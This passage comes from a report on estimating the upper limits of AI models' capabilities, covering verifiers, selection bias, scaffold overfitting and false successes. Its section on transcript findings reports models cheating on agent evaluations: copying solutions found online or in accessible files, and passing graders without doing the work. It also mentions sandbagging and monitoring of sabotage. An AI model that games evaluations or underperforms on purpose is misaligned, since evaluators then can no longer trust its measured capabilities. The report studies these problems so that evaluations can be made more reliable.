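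Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, s the share of correct attempts the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts it accepts. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability sp, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). After a rejection the user just tries again, so rejections don't affect which kind of attempt gets accepted in the end. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the first accepted one is correct is therefore

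sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

If p = 0.05, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then 50 of 1,000 attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 45 of the 140 accepted attempts, or about 32%, are correct.

A user who makes at most N attempts may also end up with no accepted answer, so the chance of submitting a correct answer is the limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − sp − f(1 − p))ᴺ.

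| Attempts allowed | At least one is correct | First accepted attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 31% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% |

The verifier looks almost perfect for the first few attempts. After 20 attempts, the user can reach almost none of the tasks that further attempts add to the union.

The odds that an accepted attempt is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by s/f, so this verifier improves the odds ninefold on any task. That gives 90% accuracy at p = 0.5 but less than 1% at p = 0.001. Reaching 90% at p = 0.05 would take an s/f of 171, which means accepting only about one wrong attempt in 190. Repeated attempts mostly add tasks with a very small p to the union, and even a fairly good verifier is of little use on those.

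For the same reason, an evaluator should calculate the limit for each task and then average the results. If half the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001, the overall limit with this verifier is about 45%. Putting the average p into the formula would give 75%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the effect on simple programming problems. They used each problem's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. For several weaker models, the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let those models catch up. When they also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When the penalty for a wrong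 program was larger than the benefit of a right one, making no attempts was sometimes best.

The verifier's error rates also depend on the model. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass the ordinary tests, for 17 models, and it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models have more errors among their accepted programs, because a weak model writes so few correct programs that even a small f can make a large proportion of the accepted ones wrong. An evaluator who measured f on one model therefore can't assume that it holds for a newer one.

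### Asking a model to judge

Where no automatic check exists, users often have another language model judge whether an attempt is correct. Iyengar examined eight such judges on 500 mathematics problems. On average they accepted 93% of correct answers but also 51% of wrong ones, so a judge's approval raised the odds that an answer was correct by a factor of only 1.8.

Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate to 95.5% for correct answers and 53.4% for wrong ones, which made s/f slightly worse. On difficult science questions, the judges' errors were less alike, and using nine calls instead of one added 1.2 percentage points with four attempts to choose from and 4.8 points with 64.

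A verifier can also do harm when there is no alternative to an attempt it rejects. Iyengar found that using a model to check software patches lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches.

A judge can compare attempts with one another instead of accepting or rejecting each one. If it gives whole-number scores, though, it often can't separate them. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), 27% of comparisons between attempts at command-line tasks ended in a tie when scored this way. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, repeats this for several criteria, and runs a tournament among the attempts. Its judge preferred the correct attempt in about 78% of pairs with one correct and one wrong.

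With five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each command-line task, this raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%, compared with a union of 92.1%. With one patch from each of three models, it scored 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best single model scored 76.8%, and the union was 84.4%.

### Combining whole agents

Software engineering has the longest record of combining complete agents, each with its own scaffold and often its own model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, collected the patches of ten agents on SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 30.6% of the tasks, and the union was 54.3%. Their system, DEI, had a language model explain the problem and each patch, then score each patch ten times on a scale of 1 to 10. By choosing the patch with the highest average score, DEI solved 35.7%.

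The same judge also helped with repeated runs of a single agent. Over ten runs, it closed 54% of the gap between the average run and the union for Moatless Tools, but only 18% for Aider.

Later systems run the patches to help choose among them. A test can't help with that choice if the patches all pass it or all fail it, so *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps editing the project's tests until at least one gives different results for different patches, then asks a model to choose using the result. With four leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 84.2% of tasks, compared with 79.2% for the best agent and 87.0% for the union.

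All four agents solved the same 70.2% of the problems, so the choice of patch mattered only for the 16.8% that only some solved. TestGRAD chose correctly on about five in six of these, while a random choice would have been right on just over half. Given the same patches, a judging model that didn't run any code did no better than the best agent, and two earlier systems that wrote tests beat that agent by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Taking the patch that passed the most of TestGRAD's tests solved 80.8% of the problems.

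| Way of choosing | Best single | Achieved | Union | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, six methods, average of four models (Zhou and colleagues) | 50.3% | 53.1% | 68.9% | 15% |
| Router among models (quoted by Shihab and colleagues) | 68.0% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 17% |
| Judge, ten agents (Zhang and colleagues) | 30.6% | 35.7% | 54.3% | 22% |
| Judge, three models (Kwok and colleagues) | 76.8% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 18% |
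| Judge, five runs of one agent (Kwok and colleagues) | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Tests, four agents (He and colleagues) | 79.2% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 64% |
| Tests, six agents (He and colleagues) | 79.2% | 83.4% | 88.0% | 48% |

The rows differ in tasks, models and number of attempts, so they can't be used to rank the techniques. Only the first and fifth rows hold the model fixed, as estimating one model's ceiling requires. Still, most of these systems closed well under half of the gap, and the exceptions were systems that ran code.

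Running code isn't always better, though, because a badly written test can reject a correct patch as easily as an inaccurate judge can. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) chose among 16 patches per problem from one small model, Qwen3-32B. Choosing with tests written by an agent solved 33.6% of the problems, and choosing with a model that scored the patches against a checklist written for each problem solved 40.6%. The union of all 16 patches solved 51.4%.

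### Building an ensemble, and why it needs fresh tasks

Running every available method takes a lot of compute, so an evaluator may want a small group that covers most of the union. Greedy ensemble selection starts with the best single method, then keeps adding whichever method solves the most tasks still unsolved until the group is large enough.

Greedy selection works well because returns diminish, meaning a method never adds more new tasks to a larger group than it would have added to a smaller one. Shihab and colleagues use this to show that the greedy group gains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the extra coverage that the best possible group of the same size would gain. This guarantee applies to the union, not to the score a user could achieve. In He and colleagues' experiment, adding a fifth and a sixth agent raised the union from 87.0% to 88.0% but lowered the achieved score from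 84.2% to 83.4%, because the selector had more wrong patches to reject. An evaluator who cares about the achieved score should therefore add a method only if it raises that score.

The greedy procedure also favours lucky methods. Suppose ten identical methods each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and the first has failed on ten tasks. On average, each of the other nine would solve five of those ten, but the best of the nine would solve about 7.3. The evaluator adds that method because of its high score, but on new tasks it will solve only about half of those that the first method fails. The best result from He and colleagues has a milder form of this problem, because they found that four agents worked best on the same 500 problems they used to report the score.

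The remedy is to choose the group on one set of tasks and score it on another. If the selector needs training, its training tasks must also stay out of the final test. Testing it on new runs of those tasks isn't enough, as a robotics experiment in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) shows. A selector chose among several movements proposed by a robot controller and was tested on starting positions it had not encountered in training. When it had trained on other attempts at the same tasks, success rose from 62.6% to 76.0%. When the tasks were new, success rose to 69.8%, only about half as large a gain.

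### Where success is evident and where it is hidden

In some fields a user can recognise success almost perfectly. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so f is zero and the limit in the formula is 100% however small p is. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects some correct proofs, or runs out of time on them, the user only has to generate more attempts. The relevant ceiling is then the union, calculated for the number of attempts the user can make.

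Passing tests is weaker evidence, because tests cover only some of what a program should do. This matters less to an attacker, who can see whether an exploit works, than to someone who wants secure software and can't be sure a patch is safe just because it passes the tests.

A laboratory protocol is near the other extreme, because it may convince a reader and still fail at the bench. Testing it takes materials, equipment and perhaps weeks of work, and a failure may be due to the protocol or to the person carrying it out. Kwok and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with agents that work on medical records, where automatic checks are expensive to build and mistakes could endanger patients. In such fields, the union includes successes that nobody could have identified at the time. A more relevant ceiling is the model's score when a given user selects among its answers as well as they realistically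 could.

That selection may include a few real trials. Suppose a user can generate as many protocols as they like but carry out only three. With the earlier values (p = 0.05, s = 0.9, f = 0.1), three unfiltered protocols would include a working one 14% of the time. Three that the verifier had accepted would include one 69% of the time, if their successes are independent. An evaluator can estimate this success rate directly by ranking the attempts with a realistic verifier and checking the top three against the answer key.

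The result depends on who does the selecting. An expert may spot a faulty protocol at a glance, while for a novice s and f may be nearly equal, which makes the filter useless. The result also depends on which selectors are available at the time. He and colleagues' selectors all worked from the same patches, yet their scores ranged from 78.6% to 84.2%. A score achieved with today's selectors is therefore not a lasting ceiling, because someone who keeps the attempts and later builds a better verifier can reach more of the union.

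## How do choosing the best method and counting false successes inflate the estimate?

An evaluator who reports the best single method doesn't need a way to identify correct attempts, but still has to choose the method. The usual way is to run several on the test and keep the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, because the method probably won partly by luck. The same selection bias inflates a perfect selector's score, except that here the evaluator makes a single choice for the whole benchmark.

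### The best of ten equal methods

If ten methods each have a 0.4 chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and all runs are independent, every method's true score is 40%. In one round of runs, though, one method might solve 34 tasks and another 47. The highest of the ten scores averages about 47.5%, so an evaluator who reports it will overstate the best single method's true score by about 7.5 points on average.

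Each score varies around its true value p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 4.9 points for p = 0.4 and N = 100 tasks. On average, the highest of M such scores exceeds p by about

c(M) × √(p(1 − p)/N),

where c(M) is the expected maximum of M draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives this error in percentage points for p = 0.4.

| Methods tried | c(M) | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,600 tasks |
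|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

The error grows slowly with the number of methods, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. In this example, running each method four times on the same 100 tasks would help as much as using 400 tasks, because every task has the same chance of success. In real benchmarks, that chance varies between tasks. If each method always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, extra runs just repeat the first result. A method that reliably solves 47 of the 100 tasks may average only 40% on the wider class of tasks that the benchmark represents, and only testing it on new tasks would show that.

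The example is also close to a worst case. Methods applied to the same model tend to solve the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together and chance creates smaller gaps between them. With a correlation of 0.75 between the scores, the error is half as large. The error also shrinks when one method has a clear lead. If one of the ten had a true score of 55%, the expected top score would be less than a point above that. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of the same problem in randomised experiments, finds the largest errors with small samples and near-ties.

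Testing even a single candidate can inflate the estimate if the evaluator keeps it only when it seems to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a harmful change measured with noise as large as the harm. If the change lowers the true score by two points, it will still appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages about one point, which overstates the true effect by about three points.

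### How large the error is on real leaderboards

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much choosing the top entry inflates its score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks, ranked the entries on it, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled this excess to the size of the full benchmark. As a check, they ranked entries on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The winner's score fell by an average of 2.38 points between the halves, and their correction reduced this gap to 0.73 points.

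On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries each combine a model with a scaffold, correcting for the choice of the best entry lowers the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. If the entries had been equally good and independent, the top score would have been about five points too high. In 2025, 7 of the 13 records set on this benchmark beat the previous one by less than the 0.9-point correction. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the corrections were 3.1 and 3.9 points.

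These leaderboards mix different models, so the figures are only a rough guide to comparisons of scaffolds around one model. These scaffolds will often have closer true scores, which makes the error larger, but they also tend to solve the same tasks, which makes it smaller.

The best-known dispute over this kind of error concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that some developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To test how much luck could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

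They also simulated the benefit of testing more versions, but the paper reports inconsistent gains: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation rested on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also noted that the two copies' margins of error overlap. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, adds that finding a version that really is better does no harm, because helping developers do so is part of a benchmark's purpose.

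The objection still stands even though the margins overlap, because selection bias comes from this kind of noise. Each copy's margin was about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, a developer who always published the higher of two identical copies would gain about six points on average. But Arena is right to separate luck from real differences, and a gain of 100 points would have to come mostly from real differences.

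Arena's stronger defence is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which reduces the effect of early luck. It said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A fixed benchmark doesn't collect new data this way, so the error stays in the score until someone runs the winning method on other tasks.

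### Tuning a method to the test

Selection bias arises even when the evaluator never changes the methods. Overfitting happens when someone adjusts a prompt or scaffold until it suits the specific test tasks. Rerunning the top-scoring method on the same tasks shows whether its score came from lucky runs, but not whether the method was overfitted, because a tuned method really is better on those tasks.

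Overfitting is a growing concern because AI agents now tune scaffolds automatically, by reading the results of earlier runs and rewriting the code. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied three such systems in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. In 21 settings where tuning significantly raised the score, they attributed an average of 54% of the gain to overfitting and 14% to extra computing. They measured overfitting by disabling each shortcut they found and recording how far the score fell, so the 54% excludes the effect of any they missed. The gain from extra computing doesn't make a ceiling estimate wrong, as long as the evaluator reports the computing budget.

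In a text-based simulation of household tasks, a scaffold tuned for a very small Qwen model solved every task used for tuning. The scaffold was a 503-line program, written by Claude Opus 4.8, that never called the Qwen model, so the perfect score reflected what Opus knew about the benchmark. An evaluator who lets a stronger model write the scaffold should therefore check which model's capability the score reflects.

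All three tuning systems found the same flaw in a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. On 21 of the 35 questions used for tuning, one option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven, and this was always the right answer. The held-out questions had the same flaw. With its tuned scaffold, the small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included this option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall held-out score of 60% would have looked like good evidence of mathematical ability.

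Most of the models in these experiments were small, and Ding and colleagues found little or no overfitting on software tasks in most settings. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested stronger models on command-line tasks. When they tuned and scored the scaffold on the same 89 tasks, the average over three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When they tuned it on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose a version and scored that version on the remaining 34, the average stayed at 63.2%. With only 34 tasks, the second test could easily have missed a real gain of two points.

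Tuning can also bring out abilities that the original scaffold didn't elicit. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 revise its own scaffold as it played, and its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. The model adapted to each game separately, using only that game's feedback, so the gain doesn't depend on a single tuned scaffold working on other tasks.

A scaffold that raises the average score may lower the ceiling. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised scaffold that solved more tasks in one attempt but left the agent less able to solve the harder ones. A scaffold tuned for one model also may not suit another. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), one tuned scaffold scored 11 points below the original when the researchers switched to a more verbose model. The new model overran the scaffold's context budget and sometimes returned nothing.

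### How to correct for the choice

The standard remedy for both errors is to choose the method on some tasks and score it on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using a few tasks for informal exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in a set usually matters more. Scoring on fewer tasks makes the estimate less precise. With 100 tasks and a true score of 40%, a final set of 25 tasks gives a standard error of about 10 points, which is larger than the 7.5-point error that the split removes.

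The held-out score is slightly too low on average, as it is when splitting runs, so it helps to also report the top score on the tasks used to choose the method.

Splitting the tasks repeatedly and averaging the results makes the estimate steadier. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reporting the results of a prompt search, using eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. Choosing and scoring a prompt on the same questions gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, on average, than choosing on half of the questions, scoring on the other half and averaging over ten such splits. For Qwen2-7B on mathematics, the default prompt scored 25.7%. After one search, the winning prompt's score was 26.5% on the questions used to choose it, 21.7% with a single split and 25.3% averaged over ten splits. The reporting method therefore affected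 whether the search seemed to help, and a single split could be badly off.

Nested cross-validation makes fuller use of a small benchmark. The evaluator divides the tasks into, say, five parts. For each part, they tune the methods and choose a winner using the other four, then score that winner on the part left out. Every task then counts toward the final score without influencing the method scored on it. If the methods are fixed, the evaluator can reanalyze recorded results without new runs, but methods that need tuning must be tuned five times. The winner may also differ from part to part, so the final score measures how well the process of tuning and choosing works rather than the performance of any one method.

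Fixing the list of methods in advance stops the number of methods from growing unnoticed and lets the evaluator estimate the error, though it doesn't remove selection bias. But evaluators often discover a scaffold's faults by running it, and a fixed list prevents them from repairing those faults. With a fixed list, OpenAI could not have repaired the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold after seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. One compromise is to allow such repairs but test the repaired scaffold on fresh tasks.

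Reporting how many methods the evaluator tried takes almost no effort. A score of 47.5% is more likely to be inflated if it was the best of ten methods than if the evaluator tried only one. The count should include informal trials and discarded settings, which the Network also advises evaluators to record.

None of these remedies would have caught the giveaway in the mathematics benchmark, because it appeared in every part of the data. An evaluator can detect such a flaw only by using tasks from a different source or by examining how the method gets its answers.

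### How false successes build up

A false success is a run that counts as solving a task but doesn't show the capability the evaluator wants to measure. The model may have guessed the answer, remembered it from its training data, or found a way to pass without doing the task, or the grader may have accepted wrong work.

In an average over runs, a rare false success has little effect. The union counts a task as solved after a single success, so it keeps every such error. If a model can't do a task but each run has an independent chance f of a false success, the chance that R runs credit the task at least once is

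1 − (1 − f)ᴿ.

| False successes per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 30 runs | 127 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 72% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% | almost 100% |

Suppose a model always solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and can't do the other 40. If 1% of its attempts at those 40 were false successes, its average score would rise only to 60.4%, but after 127 runs about 89% of the tasks would be counted as solved at least once. Epoch AI pooled roughly that many runs in its FrontierMath study, although FrontierMath answers are hard to guess and the false-success rate there was probably well below 1%.

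The formula assumes that false successes are spread evenly over the tasks. If they all come from one task with a loophole that the model always uses, the overall rate can still be 1%, but the union gains only that task. A memorised answer has the same effect, since the model will probably give it in most runs. Such errors inflate the average and the union about equally, and the inflation barely grows with more runs. An evaluator therefore needs to know where false successes occur as well as how often.

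### What evaluators have found in the transcripts

Agents can search the internet, read files and change programs, so they have more ways to get around a task than a model that only answers questions. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe the cheating that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found when it searched its past evaluations in late 2025. They count a run as cheating when the model exploits a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator built it. In some runs, the model found the solution online or in files that the evaluator had left accessible. In others, it passed automatic grading without doing the intended work.

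Models cheated successfully in about 0.3% of runs on each of two benchmarks and in 4.8% of runs on a third, a set of cybersecurity tasks. These figures are lower bounds. If the 4.8% were spread evenly across tasks, a model given ten runs at a task it cannot legitimately solve would be credited with solving it 39% of the time. But CAISI found that several models had used the same loopholes on particular tasks, so the union of tasks counted as solved would grow more slowly. Repairing those few tasks would also remove much of the error.

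Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports similar attempts in 2026 among five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and knows of no successful cheating in the reported results. It warns that more capable models could cheat in unforeseen ways or try harder to hide it.

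*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used allowed some form of cheating, through project histories that contained the solution or through web searches. The models' developers removed the histories, checked the runs with a judging model and by hand, and found no significant cheating in their final results.

Reading every transcript takes too long on a large evaluation, so CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which language models score each transcript against a list of known kinds of cheating. People then confirmed the successful cases of cheating, though both checks may have missed some. CAISI cautions that spot checks can miss rare cheating. If 0.3% of transcripts contain cheating, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 74% of the time.

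When checking a union for false successes, an evaluator can do better than reading a random sample of transcripts. A false success changes the union only if no other run solved the task, so the evaluator can start with the successful transcripts from tasks that the model solved only once or twice. A benchmark with hundreds of successful runs may have only a few dozen such transcripts.

It can be difficult to decide which successes are false. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a shortcut may show a capability, possibly an important one, other than the one the benchmark was built to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) proposes asking whether the score still supports the intended claim, regardless of whether the agent or the grader was at fault. By that standard, a model that finds a published solution online hasn't shown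 that it could have solved the problem alone. But the run is a real success if the evaluator wants to know what a person could achieve with the model and an internet connection, and if real problems of this kind often have published solutions.

### When the evaluation rejects correct work

The opposite error, which occurs when a task is impossible as written or the grader rejects a correct result, can be just as common. The latest version of the command-line benchmark that Wang and colleagues used fixes 28 of its 89 tasks, including some whose instructions didn't match their tests. The FrontierMath corrections affected a larger share of problems.

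Conflicts between the model, scaffold and test environment also hide the model's abilities. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, tool-use errors account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Some of these errors reflect a real weakness of the model, but a better scaffold would eliminate others.

The union counts a task as solved if any one answer is accepted, so repeated attempts tend to remove the effect of random rejections of correct answers while accumulating random acceptances of wrong ones. Repetition doesn't help when the answer key is wrong, because a correct answer is rejected every time.

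Evaluators have to read failed runs as well as successes to find correct work that the grader rejected. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and separated real failures from correct work that the grader had rejected, broken tasks, and runs with too little evidence to judge. An evaluator who checks only the successes will remove false credit without restoring credit that the model deserved, so the corrected estimate may be too low.

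### Why a score that is too high is not automatically safe

For most safety decisions, underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. Broken tasks and graders that reject correct work make a model look less capable than it is, so a company may release it with too little protection. Selection bias, overfitting and false successes make the model look more capable than it is, which usually leads to extra caution.

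When a high score is the reassuring result, inflation makes the risk look smaller rather than larger. For example, a company might rely on one model to detect sabotage by another. If the company tried ten monitoring prompts and reported the best score, it would expect to catch more sabotage than it really would.

Inflation can also hide progress between models. Suppose an evaluator tried ten methods on an old model with a true score of 40% and reported the best result, about 47.5%. A new model with a true score of 45% gets one run with one method and scores about 45%. The new model looks slightly weaker than the old one, so someone might approve it because of an overestimate that seemed cautious at the time. The comparison would be fairer if both models were tested with the same methods, number of runs and tasks, though a newer model may also be better at finding loopholes.

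False successes also make thresholds hard to interpret. With 127 runs and a 1% rate of false successes on every task a model can't do, a model with no ability at all would reach a union of 72%. A model that could reliably do 10% of the tasks would reach 75%, and one that could do 60% would reach 89%. An alarm set at 70% would go off for all three. Setting it at 80% would single out the third model in this test, but the right level depends on the number of runs and the rate of false successes, which the evaluator may not know.

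The inflation cannot substitute for a margin that allows for poor elicitation. Its size depends on how many methods the evaluator tried and how many loopholes the benchmark has, and neither indicates how much more the model could do with a better scaffold. Evaluators who want to be cautious can remove the errors they find and add an explicit safety margin, which others can see and dispute.

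## When does failure under every method tried show that a model cannot do a task?

Correcting for selection bias and false successes keeps an estimate from being too high, but the estimate may still be too low. The oracle union can be both too high, because it includes tasks that a user without the answer key would fail, and too low, because it leaves out any task that only an untried method would solve. A union of 61% therefore doesn't show that the model can't do the other 39%.

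*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) explains why it is so hard to show that a model lacks a capability. It defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. Proving that a model lacks a capability would therefore require ruling out every reasonable prompt. Nobody can try them all, so an evaluator needs other premises to conclude from a model's failures that it can't do a task.

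### Four premises between failure and inability

The argument from failure to inability needs roughly the following premises:

- The evaluator's methods were at least as good as any that the relevant users, or the model itself, would find.
- A model that could do the dangerous task would also have succeeded on the test tasks.
- The model made a real effort.
- Methods won't improve enough to change the result before someone can respond.

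Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give a longer list of such assumptions in *Declare and Justify*. They want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate. They think most of the assumptions are easier to defend for misuse by people than for harm by a model acting on its own.

The first premise is about how thoroughly the evaluator searched. Enough failed attempts put an upper limit on the chance that the methods tried will succeed, but not on the chance that an untried method would. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a relative standard of matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It concedes that there will always be some way to raise the score, and that how much effort is enough remains an open question.

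An evaluator can at least check a relative standard. For misuse, evaluators can use advantages that the public lacks, such as fine-tuning access and a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no such solution for autonomous models, where the evaluation has to get close to the model's true limit and nobody knows how to tell when the evaluator has done that.

If each method still solves tasks that the others miss, that is a sign that the search is incomplete. The Good–Turing estimate works for methods as well as for repeated runs. Suppose an evaluator runs six methods once each and finds 12 tasks that were each solved by only one method. Leaving out one method would have lost two tasks on average, so a seventh method of the same kind would probably add slightly fewer than two. But evaluators don't choose methods at random, and a new kind of method could add many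 more. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath study, the only system with web search solved 14 problems that no other system did.

The second premise fails if the model has another way to do the dangerous task. A model that is bad at mental arithmetic could still keep a company's accounts by writing a program, so an arithmetic test would be a poor test of its bookkeeping. Barnett and Thiergart therefore require that success on the test task be necessary for success on the real one. Experts may be able to judge whether it is necessary for human attackers, but a model might take a route that no human would think of. Failing the test is good evidence of inability if the test is an easier part of the dangerous task, but it proves little if the test is harder than that task.

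The third premise can fail when a model refuses to answer. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain, it scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score was almost no evidence of what it knew. After further training that removed the refusals and improved its biology skills, it scored above the human experts. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and then even a thorough search could give a misleading result.

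### METR's way of sorting failures

METR's 2024 guidelines for eliciting capabilities are meant to help an evaluator estimate what a moderate amount of further work would achieve without doing all of it. The evaluator improves the model's setup on a development set of tasks, then scores the model on a separate test set. The guidelines divide the remaining failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
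|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Repair it and rerun, patch it and continue the run, or count the run as a success |
| Real bottleneck | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Choose between two options |

A failure is spurious if a small amount of work would fix it and the fix would help on nearly all tasks. Spurious errors also tend to go in one direction. For example, if an agent always underestimates how hard tasks are, a line in the prompt may correct it. If it underestimates some tasks and overestimates others, no simple instruction will help, and METR counts the failure as real.

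The evaluator works on the development set until they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important causes. Any failures that remain on the test set then count as real failures. Reviewers can read the transcripts to check whether the evaluator followed these rules. But the five-cause cutoff only limits the evaluator's work, and fixing a sixth cause might have helped just as much.

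In METR's tradeoffs, a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so the agent with the fix and the agent without it are two methods that solve different tasks. METR allows the evaluator to repair these failures on the test set, as if they were spurious. Alternatively, the evaluator can look for a reasonable compromise on the development set and treat any failures that remain on the test set as real.

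These options can produce quite different estimates. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the tool agent solves 43 on average, but only two of the 20 tasks that suit the plain prompt. Suppose the evaluator correctly traces the other 18 failures to the agent setup.

| Treatment of the 18 failures | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 43 |
| Rerun them with the plain prompt | 52 |
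| Count them as successes | 61 |

Leaving the failures as they are gives the score of the best single method. Rerunning them gives about 51, the score of a perfect selector, plus a little for the second attempt. Counting them as successes adds nine more tasks, although the plain prompt would fail on those too. That total equals the oracle union by coincidence.

The right option depends on who will use the model. Someone with one task can adjust the scaffold until it suits that task, so repairing tradeoffs gives the better estimate of what they could achieve. A company that runs thousands of varied jobs through one scaffold can't adjust it for each job, so the lower figure is the better estimate for that company. METR's guidelines leave the choice to the evaluator, so two careful teams could follow them and report scores nine or even 18 points apart.

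The guidelines include some protection against a developer that wants a low score. If excluding or redoing faulty runs lowers the score significantly, METR treats this as evidence of manipulation. METR calls the recommendations "informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types behave as expected.

### How much better elicitation has added

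METR measured the elicitation gap in another 2024 study by testing increasingly capable agents on 195 moderately easy tasks. A simple agent scaffold solved 5% of them with GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) and 30% with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight actions at every step. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

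METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's capability dramatically once a developer has trained it well for agent work. It cautioned that the tasks were chosen partly because their difficulty would separate these agents, which may have exaggerated the differences. But it also noted that it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited service, and that dangerous tasks may be further from what OpenAI had already trained for, which would leave more room for improvement.

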